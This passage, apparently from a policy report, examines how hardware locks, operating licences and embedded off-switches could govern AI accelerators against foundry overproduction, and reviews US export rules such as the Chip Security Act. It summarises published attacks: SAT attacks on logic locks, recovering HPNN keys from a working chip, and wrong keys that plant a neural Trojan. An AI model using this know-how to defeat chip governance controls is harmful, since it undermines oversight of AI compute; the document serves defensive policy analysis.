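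This evidence makes the attack plausible, but it does not show that anyone has disabled a lock this way. It is also too old to show how easily a foundry could alter masks for today's most advanced chips. Engels and colleagues have the better argument about expertise, because the skills and tools that Plaza and Markov count as barriers deter outsiders much more than they deter a foundry, which uses them in its ordinary business.

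The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Engels and colleagues accept that locking raises the cost of piracy and would probably stop a single dishonest employee. It also protects against a thief who intercepts the layout file but has no chips to examine. They object that a determined foundry can spread the cost of one mask change over any number of surplus chips. A designer could raise that cost by placing many separate security blocks around the chip, as discussed in the next section.

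### Inspecting finished chips

The designer could try to detect altered masks by examining some of the chips it receives. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) demonstrates one way to do this, by photographing finished chips through the silicon with infrared light. On a 55 nm chip, the images show blocks of memory and individual transistors in the large circuits that drive the external pins. But each pixel covers about 1.13 micrometres, so an ordinary logic gate would be little more than one pixel tall and a couple of pixels wide. A change to a single wire at a gate's input would be too small to see.

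These sample images do not provide a detection rate for altered chips. They suggest that the method could reveal a large block that was missing or out of place, but not the kind of mask modification Engels and colleagues describe. Other optical methods have a similar limit. Tan and colleagues report that images of the light transistors emit have revealed some hardware Trojans, because those circuits were large enough to stand out. On a chip with backside power, the metal that blocks a laser would also hinder infrared inspection.

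An inspector can see much finer detail with an electron microscope by stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. Engels and colleagues point out that the foundry could hide from this too, by disguising an altered gate to look like the original or by changing a transistor's doping, the impurities that control how it conducts, without changing the wiring. A laser may help here because it responds to how transistors behave. Krachenfels and colleagues note that optical methods can identify the function of gates that look alike under a microscope. The designer would have to test the relevant gates on a working chip, within the same resolution limits that hamper an attacker.

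Even a perfect inspection covers only the chips that the designer has. If a share *q* of the delivered chips came from altered masks, a random sample of *s* chips would include at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *q*)ˢ.

If *q*, the share of delivered chips made with altered masks, is 1 percent, a sample of 300 chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the foundry completes the order with the original masks and alters them afterwards, *q* is zero, and no sample of delivered chips can reveal the change. Engels and colleagues consider single-batch orders, which are common for military products, particularly vulnerable for this reason.

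If a chip stays in production for years, the foundry has to wait until the last genuine order is complete or pay for a second set of masks. If it waits, the chip may be worth much less by the time it can sell its surplus.

To detect the later wafers, the designer has to monitor the masks and the production line or find the surplus chips on the market. In the remote attack on EPIC, the surplus chips would all have the same public key, so the designer could recognise them by comparing two. If the foundry had built the internal key into the masks instead, comparing public keys might not identify the chips, and the designer would have to look for the altered circuit.

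## Locks and recurring licences on AI accelerators

An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run large AI models, spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Each artificial neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the result on to other neurons. A network can often work despite a few wrong products, which makes a weak lock even weaker. However, multipliers are hard for SAT solvers to analyse, which slows one of the main attacks on locking.

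### Wrong keys that cost little accuracy

Locks that resist the SAT attack do so by making wrong keys nearly harmless. In *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on neural networks. They simulated an 80386 processor and locked its multiplier with a version of SFLL, which strips chosen input patterns from a circuit. Whenever the multiplier received an input affected by the wrong key, the simulator replaced the product with a random value. They ran nine general programs and five image-recognition tasks on the processor, then repeated the runs with stronger and weaker versions of the lock.

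Wrong keys did less damage as the lock became more resistant to the SAT attack. On the most error-tolerant tasks, they visibly reduced accuracy only when the lock was weak enough for the attack to break it in about 1,000 iterations, which take a few minutes. The researchers found no setting that both resisted the attack and made the networks inaccurate.

Their remedy, Strong Anti-SAT, concentrates the errors where they hurt most. Many networks have similarly distributed weights, so some values turn up constantly. The designer measures how much accuracy a network loses when every multiplication involving a given value goes wrong, and picks *m* damaging values. Every wrong key then corrupts at least one of them. For *n* locked input bits, the SAT attack needs about

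(2ⁿ + *m*)/2

queries. With 32 bits that is about 2.1 billion, or 50 days at the two milliseconds per query estimated earlier for a scan chain.

In simulation, wrong keys reduced the networks' accuracy. But when the researchers compared the formula with actual attacks, they locked 14 input bits, for which the formula gives about 8,200 queries, or 16 seconds. The designer also has to predict what buyers will run. A buyer who knew the critical values could probably round the affected weights to neighbouring values, much as programmers can avoid a processor's faulty instructions.

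A foundry selling surplus accelerators could also choose a wrong key that sabotages one kind of input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) explored this attack in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*. They froze the network's weights and used ordinary training software to adjust the key until the network misclassified the target category and got the others right. On ResNeXt29, an image classifier with ten categories, the resulting keys lowered accuracy by an average of 74 percentage points in the target category and 1.7 points in the other nine.

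An overproducer with no interest in sabotage could use the same search to find a key that harms no category, which should be easier. But the experiment simulated a lock on only one hardware neuron, and the networks were shallow compared with leading models. Xu and colleagues expect one neuron to matter less in a deeper network, but they also point out that a real accelerator would run many of the network's neurons on each locked circuit, which would give the key more influence.

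### Locking the model to the chip

A related group of locks protects the trained network instead of the chip. In HPNN, one such lock, circuits in the accelerator can flip the sign of selected neurons' sums, and each key bit controls one flip. The developer trains the network with the correct flips, so the published weights should be useless on hardware without the key. Li (2023), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*, tested this on three image-recognition networks. The last column gives the average accuracy over 16 random wrong keys.

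| Network | Neurons | Accuracy with the correct key | Key bits | Accuracy with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 330 | 98.1% | 32 / 64 / 128 | 27.6% / 10.4% / 7.5% |
| LeNet variant | 8,094 | 99.0% | 32 / 64 / 128 | 86.7% / 49.9% / 16.4% |
| AlexNet | 716,554 | 91.7% | 64 / 128 / 256 | 91.7% / 91.5% / 91.0% |

The smallest network became useless, but the largest barely changed. Li thinks the reason is dropout, a training technique that makes a network less dependent on any one neuron. Size is probably another reason, since 256 key bits directly affect fewer than one in 2,000 of AlexNet's neurons. The position of the key bits also matters. In the LeNet variant, 64 key bits reduced accuracy by 49.1 percentage points when placed in the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but by only 4.7 points in the convolutional layers, which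 scan the image for local patterns.

Li also recovered the complete key in all nine cases. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero when its sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. Flipping the sign does not move the point at which the sum is zero, so an attacker can find that point from the published weights and feed the working chip inputs just to either side of it. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is active, which reveals the key bit. Where this failed, Li trained the missing bits as Xu and colleagues did and checked the result against the chip. The hardest case took 15,258 queries and just under 14 minutes. The attack assumes calculations with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and Li warns that it may be less reliable with the shorter formats that industry increasingly uses.

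*Deep-Lock* (2020) locks the weights themselves with a key schedule derived from a master key on the device. It reports that a wrong key severely degrades accuracy and that further training does not restore it to a useful level. This may protect a model from theft, but it does little against overproduction, because someone who buys a surplus accelerator can load their own model with unlocked weights. With HPNN, they can train a network to suit whatever key the chip holds.

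### Multipliers and SAT solvers

Multipliers are hard for SAT solvers, but this helps the designer less than it first appears. Zhong and Guin timed the SAT attack on locked versions of c6288, a standard multiplier circuit. With 55 key bits, the solver took 1,189 seconds but had finished all 45 of its queries after 57. It spent the rest of the time proving that no distinguishing input remained, a step an overproducer can skip. With 50 key bits, the queries took six seconds.

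These are small circuits, and a designer could try to make every query as hard as the final proof, as Zhong and Guin recommend. However, queries that are hard for today's solvers may become easier. *NNgSAT* (2020) notes that existing attacks fail on such structures and proposes using a neural network to guide the solver through them.

Multipliers are also vulnerable in a way that most logic is not, because everyone knows what they should compute. The foundry can generate any number of correct answers on an ordinary computer and use them to test keys, so it does not need an activated chip and can start before any go on sale. If all the multipliers on the chip share a key, finding the key to one unlocks the rest.

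A hard multiplier does not protect against a foundry that reads the key with a probe or alters the masks so that the circuit no longer needs the key. The foundry can also use a wrong key if the resulting errors are small enough for a neural network to tolerate. For an AI accelerator, a lock that stops the chip is therefore more useful than one that makes it miscalculate.

### From activation to a renewable licence

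Activation normally happens once. After that the chip works for as long as the hardware lasts, whoever owns it and whatever they do with it. One-time activation is enough to count chips at the factory, but it gives nobody control over a chip that is later smuggled or stolen.

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip must renew periodically to keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licences mainly for enforcing American export controls on data-centre AI chips. Each chip would contain a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless it has valid, up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a current licence for that particular chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences, and could refuse to renew one if the owner had obtained the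 chip illegally or would not take part in a required inspection of its use.

According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions the proposal required, and some commercial products already used hardware licences. But the chips' makers had not designed these functions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore suggested introducing the system in stages. Exported chips would first get a simple licence through an update to their firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's hardware). Later chips would show visible evidence of tampering, and eventually chips would resist tampering altogether. CNAS estimated that the technical work would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

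*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) developed the firmware stage a few months later under the name Offline Licensing. It mainly requires that the chip run only firmware it can verify and that the owner be unable to reinstall an older version that lacks the restriction. Nvidia's published description of the H100, one of its AI accelerators, implied that the chip already had both features, so licensing could begin without new hardware. However, owners could save up licences and keep using their chips after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. The paper's proposed remedies are to have chips report whether they are using their licences and to add several usage meters that check one another.

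In August of the same year, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed a more ambitious system. A separate secure processor would inspect the instructions sent to the accelerator and apply rules that governments could change later, such as requiring a current licence for computations above a certain size. Both processors would sit in a sealed case that permanently disables the chip if anyone breaks in, perhaps with a tiny charge of nanothermite, an explosive-like material. The memo gave the end of 2025 as a hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. It did not cover the security of the assembly chain, including the inspection of factories.

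All these designs depend on one protected component per chip, so a foundry that wants to sell unlicensed chips would have to defeat only that component.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the control over the whole chip. Petrie had previously proposed a firmware-based off-switch, but came to regard such mechanisms as vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point. In the new design, thousands of small circuits called security blocks each control a simple but necessary operation, and each independently requires permission to continue.

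A block has a counter, the usage allowance, which works as follows:

1. When the chip receives power, the allowance is zero and the block does no work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out through the chip's owner to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
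5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a block controls a billion operations per second. A licence for 86.4 trillion operations would then keep it running for a day. To disable a stolen chip, the authoriser only has to stop signing licences. It doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which matters because it might not know where the chip is and the thief could keep the chip offline.

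The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Petrie proposes 128 random bits, generated by a small ring of gates whose timing fluctuates unpredictably. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, there would be about 36 trillion old licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched one of theirs would be about one in 10²⁵. The nonce also limits hoarding, because an owner cannot obtain a licence for a nonce that the block has not yet generated. Any allowance already stored disappears when the power goes off.

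A block can control an addition or, in Petrie's simplest example, a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Neural networks' tolerance of errors is much less useful to an attacker when a block controls a switch, because stopping the switch prevents data from arriving at all. An owner might still rewrite the software to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes checking the layout to make sure that every data path passes through several blocks.

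Most of a block's area goes to checking signatures. Petrie uses ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve method, and cites a compact published circuit of about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks,

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The area is therefore a minor cost, provided that the compact circuit can check signatures quickly enough. With licences renewed about once a day, speed should not be a problem.

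### A licence check without a secret

The private key stays with the authoriser, and the designer wires only the public key into the chip. The RSA numbers from the EPIC example illustrate the principle, although ECDSA uses different mathematics. The block holds the public key (7, 77). If its nonce is 19, the authoriser uses the private exponent 43 to compute the licence 61, and the block accepts it because 61⁷ mod 77 = 19. If the next nonce is 24, the old licence fails and the block needs 52, because 52⁷ mod 77 = 24. Someone who reads every wire in the block learns the public key, which is enough to check a licence but, with keys of realistic length, not to produce one.

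| | Lock with a shared internal key | EPIC | Petrie's main design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in a working chip | The internal key | The internal key and the chip's private key | None |
| What a probe gives the attacker | The key to every copy | The design, and a key to build into altered masks | Only the public key |
| How long one authorisation lasts | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Until the allowance runs out |

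A logic lock has to hide its internal key because the circuit needs the key to compute correctly. Petrie's blocks hide nothing about the circuit, so probing is pointless and the SAT attack has no key to find. For the same reason, a chip with its blocks disabled is a normal accelerator. The design protects against unauthorised use but not against design theft.

Petrie recommends mixing in other types of block in case one type has a flaw. One alternative replaces the random nonce with the block's identity and a counter, which needs about 2,000 one-time memory bits for five years of daily licences. Another uses AES with a key that the block shares with the authoriser, because a future quantum computer could break ECDSA. A third avoids cryptography by storing 10,000 secret bits and requiring each licence to reveal 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. An attacker who had recorded 100 monthly licences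 would know at most half of the bits, and Petrie estimates that guessing the rest would take about a year.

The last two types contain secrets that someone has to write into each chip. If the foundry writes them, it knows them.

### The design against a foundry

The main adversary Petrie considers is a well-funded group outside government, rather than a foundry. Such a group, for example a secret project with a billion dollars, would try to unlock 10,000 or more chips without anyone noticing. He also considers a more ambitious case, in which the adversary is a state that has the chips and may have helped design or manufacture them.

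The large number of blocks is a strong defence against the first adversary, who has finished chips and would have to edit them one at a time with a focused ion beam. If each of 10,000 blocks needed a one-minute edit, a single chip would take about a week. Petrie adds that the most common ion beams are too coarse for the processes used to make AI accelerators, and that the security transistors can sit so close to the working ones that a slip would ruin the chip.

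A foundry that prints extra chips from the designer's unaltered masks would also gain little, because each surplus chip starts with an allowance of zero and needs a continuing supply of licences rather than a single activation. However, nothing in the main type of block identifies the chip, so the authoriser cannot tell which chip produced a nonce. The owner of a licensed chip could submit nonces from a surplus chip and run that one instead. The authoriser still controls the total amount of licensed work, but it would need another way of identifying chips to control which of them do it.

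The defence is weaker if the foundry changes the masks, because a change to a mask appears in every chip printed afterwards, whereas the week of editing in the example above has to be repeated for each chip. The foundry could leave the blocks working, replace the authoriser's public key with its own, and sign licences for its customers.

Making this change in 10,000 places is much more work than disconnecting the few wires that would defeat EPIC, and probably too much for ordinary mask repair. But the foundry has the layout file, so if the blocks are copies of a few standard drawings, software could make the same change in all of them. The foundry would then need new masks only for the affected layers. Using several independently designed blocks, as Petrie suggests, would add to the work, as would giving the same block many different layouts. In the opening section's terms, the design raises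 *F*, the one-off cost of defeating the lock, but leaves *a*, the cost of unlocking each further chip, close to zero. A foundry can recover a high one-off cost quickly on expensive chips.

To guard against a compromised supply chain, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of the manufactured chips. Thousands of changes should be easier to find than one. But like any inspection of delivered chips, this would miss any changes the foundry makes to the masks after completing the order. Chips with the foundry's own public key would also never contact the real authoriser, which would have no record of them.

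### What the design would cost

Petrie admits that adding the blocks is harder than their small area suggests. Thousands of extra circuits make it harder to lay out a chip so that all its signals arrive on time, and a flaw in the blocks could disable legitimate customers' chips. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate. New hardware takes years to develop, and accelerators already in use would keep working without the blocks until their owners replaced them.

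Recurring licences also complicate operation. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which some owners may not want to allow from a data centre they have deliberately cut off from the internet. That figure fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks, and one with 10,000 would need to send 160 kilobytes. If the connection to the authoriser fails, licences that last several days give the owner time to restore it or to carry the data on a storage device. A power cut is more disruptive because it resets every allowance to zero, so no chip can resume work without a new licence.

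The authoriser's private keys become a target as well. A thief who copied the keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would eventually shut down all the chips. Petrie proposes backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign.

His paper reports no manufactured chip or prototype. It bases its size estimates on other researchers' published circuits and does not test any attack on a working security block. Ordinary logic locking is further along in practice, since Liu and colleagues mention a locked processor that was already on sale in 2021.

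## Which ungoverned AI chips a lock could stop

Whoever holds the keys to a lock controls it, so the lock can enforce rules about AI chips only if the keyholder follows those rules. Ungoverned chips, meaning AI chips in use without the features or permissions that the rules require, can leave a foundry by four routes, and who holds the keys differs for each route.

| Route | Who holds the keys | Does a lock help? | What else would help |
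|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry prints extra copies from the designer's unaltered masks | The designer, or a regulator that issues operating licences | Yes, if a locked chip is useless and activation happens outside the foundry | Checks on the yield the foundry reports |
| The foundry prints copies from altered masks | In effect, the foundry | Only by raising the one-off cost | Oversight of masks and wafers, and inspection of chips on the market |
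| The foundry or its government makes chips of its own design | The foundry or its government | No | Limits on chip-making machines and memory, or a treaty with inspections |
| A designer orders chips and hides what they are or who will use them | That designer | No | Checks on customers and designs before manufacture |

Engineers designed locks to stop surplus copies made from unaltered masks. These copies contain every governance feature the designer built in, and they need keys the foundry does not have. A lock on an AI accelerator has to stop the chip completely, because a neural network may tolerate occasional wrong answers. An operating licence is a useful second barrier, since a surplus chip that was somehow activated would still stop when its allowance ran out.

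If the foundry alters the masks, it can decide which keys the chip accepts, or whether the chip needs one at all. The high price of AI chips makes this more tempting. At a hypothetical profit of $20,000 per chip, 5,000 surplus accelerators would earn $100 million, ten times the cost of the mask set in the opening section's example, so a foundry could afford to replace the whole set. The expected loss from getting caught, *L* in the opening section's inequality, is likely to deter a large foundry more than the cost of defeating the lock.

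No outsider holds a key to a chip that the foundry or its government designed, so other countries can only make such chips harder to produce. The MATCH Act, an American bill, takes this approach. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allied governments. An earlier version would have stopped these companies from servicing restricted machines already in use, but the revised bill would allow servicing with American permission.

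### The Sophgo order

The best-known example of a designer evading the rules came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. American export controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

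The quantity is uncertain. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited government officials' estimate of more than two million dies. The following month, Reuters quoted RAND researcher Lennart Heim's estimate of nearly three million. Neither figure comes from a published count by TSMC or a court. Even the lower estimate is far larger than the surplus in any of the earlier examples.

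In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Reuters reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

A lock would not have prevented any of this, because Sophgo had ordered the dies and, under an activation scheme like EPIC, TSMC would have requested the keys from Sophgo. A regulator that controlled operating licences could have refused to license the chips, but only if Sophgo had built a licence check into the design. TSMC had the layout, so it could in principle have looked for a licence check, but it would first have had to recognise the design as an AI chip that needed one.

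### The foundry due diligence rule

The Biden administration responded with a rule that it announced in January 2025, days before leaving office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, explains that foundries had struggled to detect customers who misrepresented a chip's performance. The rule covers logic chips made with 16/14 nm processes and below. It presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip and needs an export licence unless a trusted company attests that it is not. The attestation can come from:

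- a chip designer that the US government has approved or authorised;
- the foundry, if it also packages the chip;
- an approved packaging and testing company.

According to CSIS, the earlier threshold for control was 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. The new threshold is between 30 and 40 billion transistors, depending on whether the chip has such memory and on the year of export. Foundries must also complete a vetting form for each designer they serve and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency.

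Eligible designers must be located in Taiwan or a close American ally, and their headquarters cannot be in China. Sophgo could not qualify, so its own description of a chip would no longer be enough. An approved packaging company or the foundry would have to vouch for the chip. This addresses the weakness that the Sophgo order exposed, but it also burdens companies whose chips have nothing to do with AI, because a foundry that cannot get a reliable attestation may be unable to export an ordinary chip.

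The foundry rule appeared alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. In October 2025, Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described the Diffusion Rule as "now-rescinded". The foundry rule is a separate regulation, so that decision did not repeal it. Under its timetable, designers with only temporary authorisation had to apply for approval after 13 April 2026. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the government has since changed the rule or how strictly it enforces it.

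The foundry rule does not address overproduction. Its attestations cover what a chip can do and who designed it, which are the same for an ordered chip and a surplus copy. A foundry that secretly sold surplus Nvidia accelerators to a banned buyer would break ordinary export controls. But none of the duties CSIS describes requires the foundry to show that the number of chips it made matches the number ordered.

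### A legal duty on the designer alone

Suppose a law requires every designer of AI chips to build in a governance feature but places no duty on foundries. If the foundry is honest, the law is enough to govern the chips of every designer that obeys it, because the foundry makes the design it receives and only as many chips as were ordered.

If a foundry is careless, an employee might run extra wafers and sell the chips. Those chips would still contain the governance feature, and a lock that has to be opened outside the foundry would stop them from working. A careless foundry might also accept an order from a designer that ignores the law. Only checking customers and their designs can prevent that, which is why the American rule places duties on the foundry.

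A hostile foundry can print altered copies without the feature even if the designer obeys the law. The designer may not know about these copies, so punishing the designer would achieve little. The law could require the designer to audit its foundry, but the designer would need a right to inspect masks and production records, and most foundries must keep many other customers' designs secret.

The foundry's location determines who can inspect and punish it. A government can send inspectors into a factory on its own territory, seize records and prosecute managers. If the factory is abroad, the government needs the host government's help or other leverage. The United States has such leverage over TSMC because foreign foundries use American technology and the US applies its export controls to what they make with it. CSIS warns that these powers will weaken if the American lead in technology erodes.

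Leverage over a foundry also depends on what it has to lose. A billion-dollar penalty is a serious threat to a company that relies on American customers and equipment, but not to one that has already lost access to both. If the host government itself wants ungoverned chips, it can order the foundry to make them and keep foreign inspectors out. A lock, or a law binding the designer, might delay such a government while its engineers alter the masks, but neither would stop it from producing its own design.

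### The Chip Security Act

The other main American measure, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced on 26 March 2026 that the committee had approved the bill, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

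By early December 2026 they had nearly succeeded. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The bill's text was due within days, and both chambers still had to pass it before the Act could become law.

Unnamed sources told Eastland that the Act had undergone minimal changes. A detailed public version dates from June, when its sponsor offered it as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has illegally gone to a country of concern. The options include:

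- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another reliable one, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.

The Secretary could not use the Act to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The mechanism requirements would also not apply to a company that fabricates chips but does not design them, so TSMC would have no duty under the Act to install or check a mechanism in a chip it makes for Nvidia.

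Huizenga's text has no provision on overproduction, but it would allow the Secretary to keep a record of exported AI chips, with each chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making them. Foundries are not exempt from this part. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the March version, Congress's budget office (CBO) expects companies to have the information readily available and puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year. BIS would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

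Such a register would be a form of passive metering and could reveal surplus chips. But a foundry hiding surplus chips would not report them, so BIS would need to find the chips or compare the register with other production records.

The register is also optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this and to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms is now a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, so a law passed in December 2026 might not affect chips until December 2027. Better mechanisms could take about four years. The point about inspections is sound, although the Act would not stop the Commerce Department from inspecting unannounced.

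Parts of the bill weakened between March and June. The March text that Rehman quotes required a rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering, but under the June text the rule "may include" such a duty. The June version also makes the first mechanisms depend on what the Commerce Department recommends in a report to Congress.

The foundry rule deals with dishonest customers and the Chip Security Act deals with chips that are diverted after export, so neither is directed at a foundry that overproduces chips. This partly reflects the cases that officials have faced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on the Entity List that month. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and was alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China, which would not have required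 surplus chips from a foundry.

### Counting what goes into a chip

Counting can reveal chips made from altered masks, which a lock may not stop at all, but it does not prevent a surplus chip from working. An inspector can start by multiplying the number of wafers the foundry processed by the number of chip sites on each. This gives only an upper limit on the number of working chips, because some are defective. If 125,000 chip sites pass through the factory and the designer receives 100,000 chips, a yield of 80 percent would mean that no working chips are missing. If the true yield is 84 percent, 5,000 are missing. The inspector therefore needs the test results or the rejected chips as well as the wafer count.

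Memory sales provide a separate check on overproduction. If each accelerator needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, an order of 100,000 uses 600,000 stacks, and 5,000 surplus accelerators need another 30,000. The memory usually comes from a different company, whose sales records the inspector can compare with the foundry's. But the packaging company could hide the surplus by claiming that it ruined 5 percent of its accelerators during assembly, which would account for about 31,600 extra stacks. To check that claim, the inspector would have to ask for the ruined packages.

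Packaging records are most useful when a company other than the foundry does the packaging, because the foundry then cannot falsify both its own figures and the packaging figures without help.

| Method | Extra copies from unaltered masks | Copies from altered masks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock with activation outside the foundry | Keeps them inert | May have no effect | The foundry can change the circuit |
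| Wafer records | Can reveal them | Can reveal them | False yield figures, or an undeclared production line |
| Packaging and memory records | Can reveal them | Can reveal them | False scrap figures, or secret suppliers |
| Samples from the market | Can reveal them | Can reveal them | Surplus chips may be hidden or carry copied identifiers |

Records work best in a country whose government will let inspectors in. They are also more useful against a foundry that cares about its reputation, because a discrepancy may make customers leave even if nobody can prove fraud. A designer that fears a hostile foundry needs both a lock to stop casual overproduction and records to make a secret mask change risky.

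### Estimating the surplus from a sample

An inspector without factory records can examine chips in data centres and on the resale market. Let *R* be the number of registered chips and *u* the share of sampled chips that are not in the register. If the sample is representative, registered chips make up 1 − *u* of all chips in use, so the total is *R*/(1 − *u*) and the surplus is

*Ru*/(1 − *u*).

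Suppose a designer has registered 100,000 chips and an inspector finds that 25 of 500 sampled chips are unregistered. Then *u* is 5 percent and the estimated surplus is about 5,300. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,500 to 7,800. If all 500 chips had been registered, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that the surplus was below about 600.

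The estimate assumes that every chip in use, registered or not, is equally likely to enter the sample. This is doubtful, because people who buy surplus chips have a reason to hide them. If a surplus chip is only a fifth as likely to enter the sample as a registered one, the same 25 finds would imply about 26,300 surplus chips. The bias could also go the other way, because a sample of chips that customs officers seized from smugglers might contain a far higher share of surplus chips than the market does.

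The foundry could also copy identifiers. If it gives each of 5,300 surplus chips the serial number of a registered one, every chip in the inspector's sample will appear genuine. The inspector could notice two chips with the same number, but a random sample of 500 has only about a one-in-nine chance of containing such a pair. An identifier from a PUF is harder to copy, unless the foundry alters the masks so that the PUF gives a preset output. Location checks would also help, since a server would detect two chips reporting the same identifier from different places, but the owner of a surplus chip can avoid these checks by keeping it offline.

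### What chip makers object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

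Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. It does not show that the software would work if a chip's owner tried to deceive it, and the chips that most need tracking are likely to have such owners.

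The security objection is stronger. Nvidia has argued since August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. Operating licences carry a similar risk if someone steals or destroys the signing keys. Even if the keys are safe, foreign buyers have to accept that the seller's government may be able to stop their computers.

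Huizenga's text largely meets these objections. It rules out compulsory kill switches and would require the Commerce Department to study whether stronger mechanisms would slow chips down or create new vulnerabilities. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed too great a burden on American competitiveness. With these concessions, however, the Act could not require the kind of control that would stop a surplus or stolen chip from working.

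Supporters also argue that hardware controls could increase trust. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a reliable location check would let a buyer prove at low cost that it still has its chips. Governments might then allow sales to countries where they would otherwise restrict them for fear of smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments would need very high confidence before relaxing export controls, and that a careless design could expose trade secrets or become a tool of surveillance. Their argument is more convincing for location checks, which give the buyer something in return, than for a remote off-switch.

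### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates cloud companies' billing records "currently deployable". Meters built into the chip to count its computations, including Petrie's blocks, are in the third category, "requires R&D", because they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests.

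A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because the counters were built for debugging and software can access them. Ansari suggests using them where data-centre owners cooperate, and using a separate processor in a sealed enclosure where the stakes are higher.

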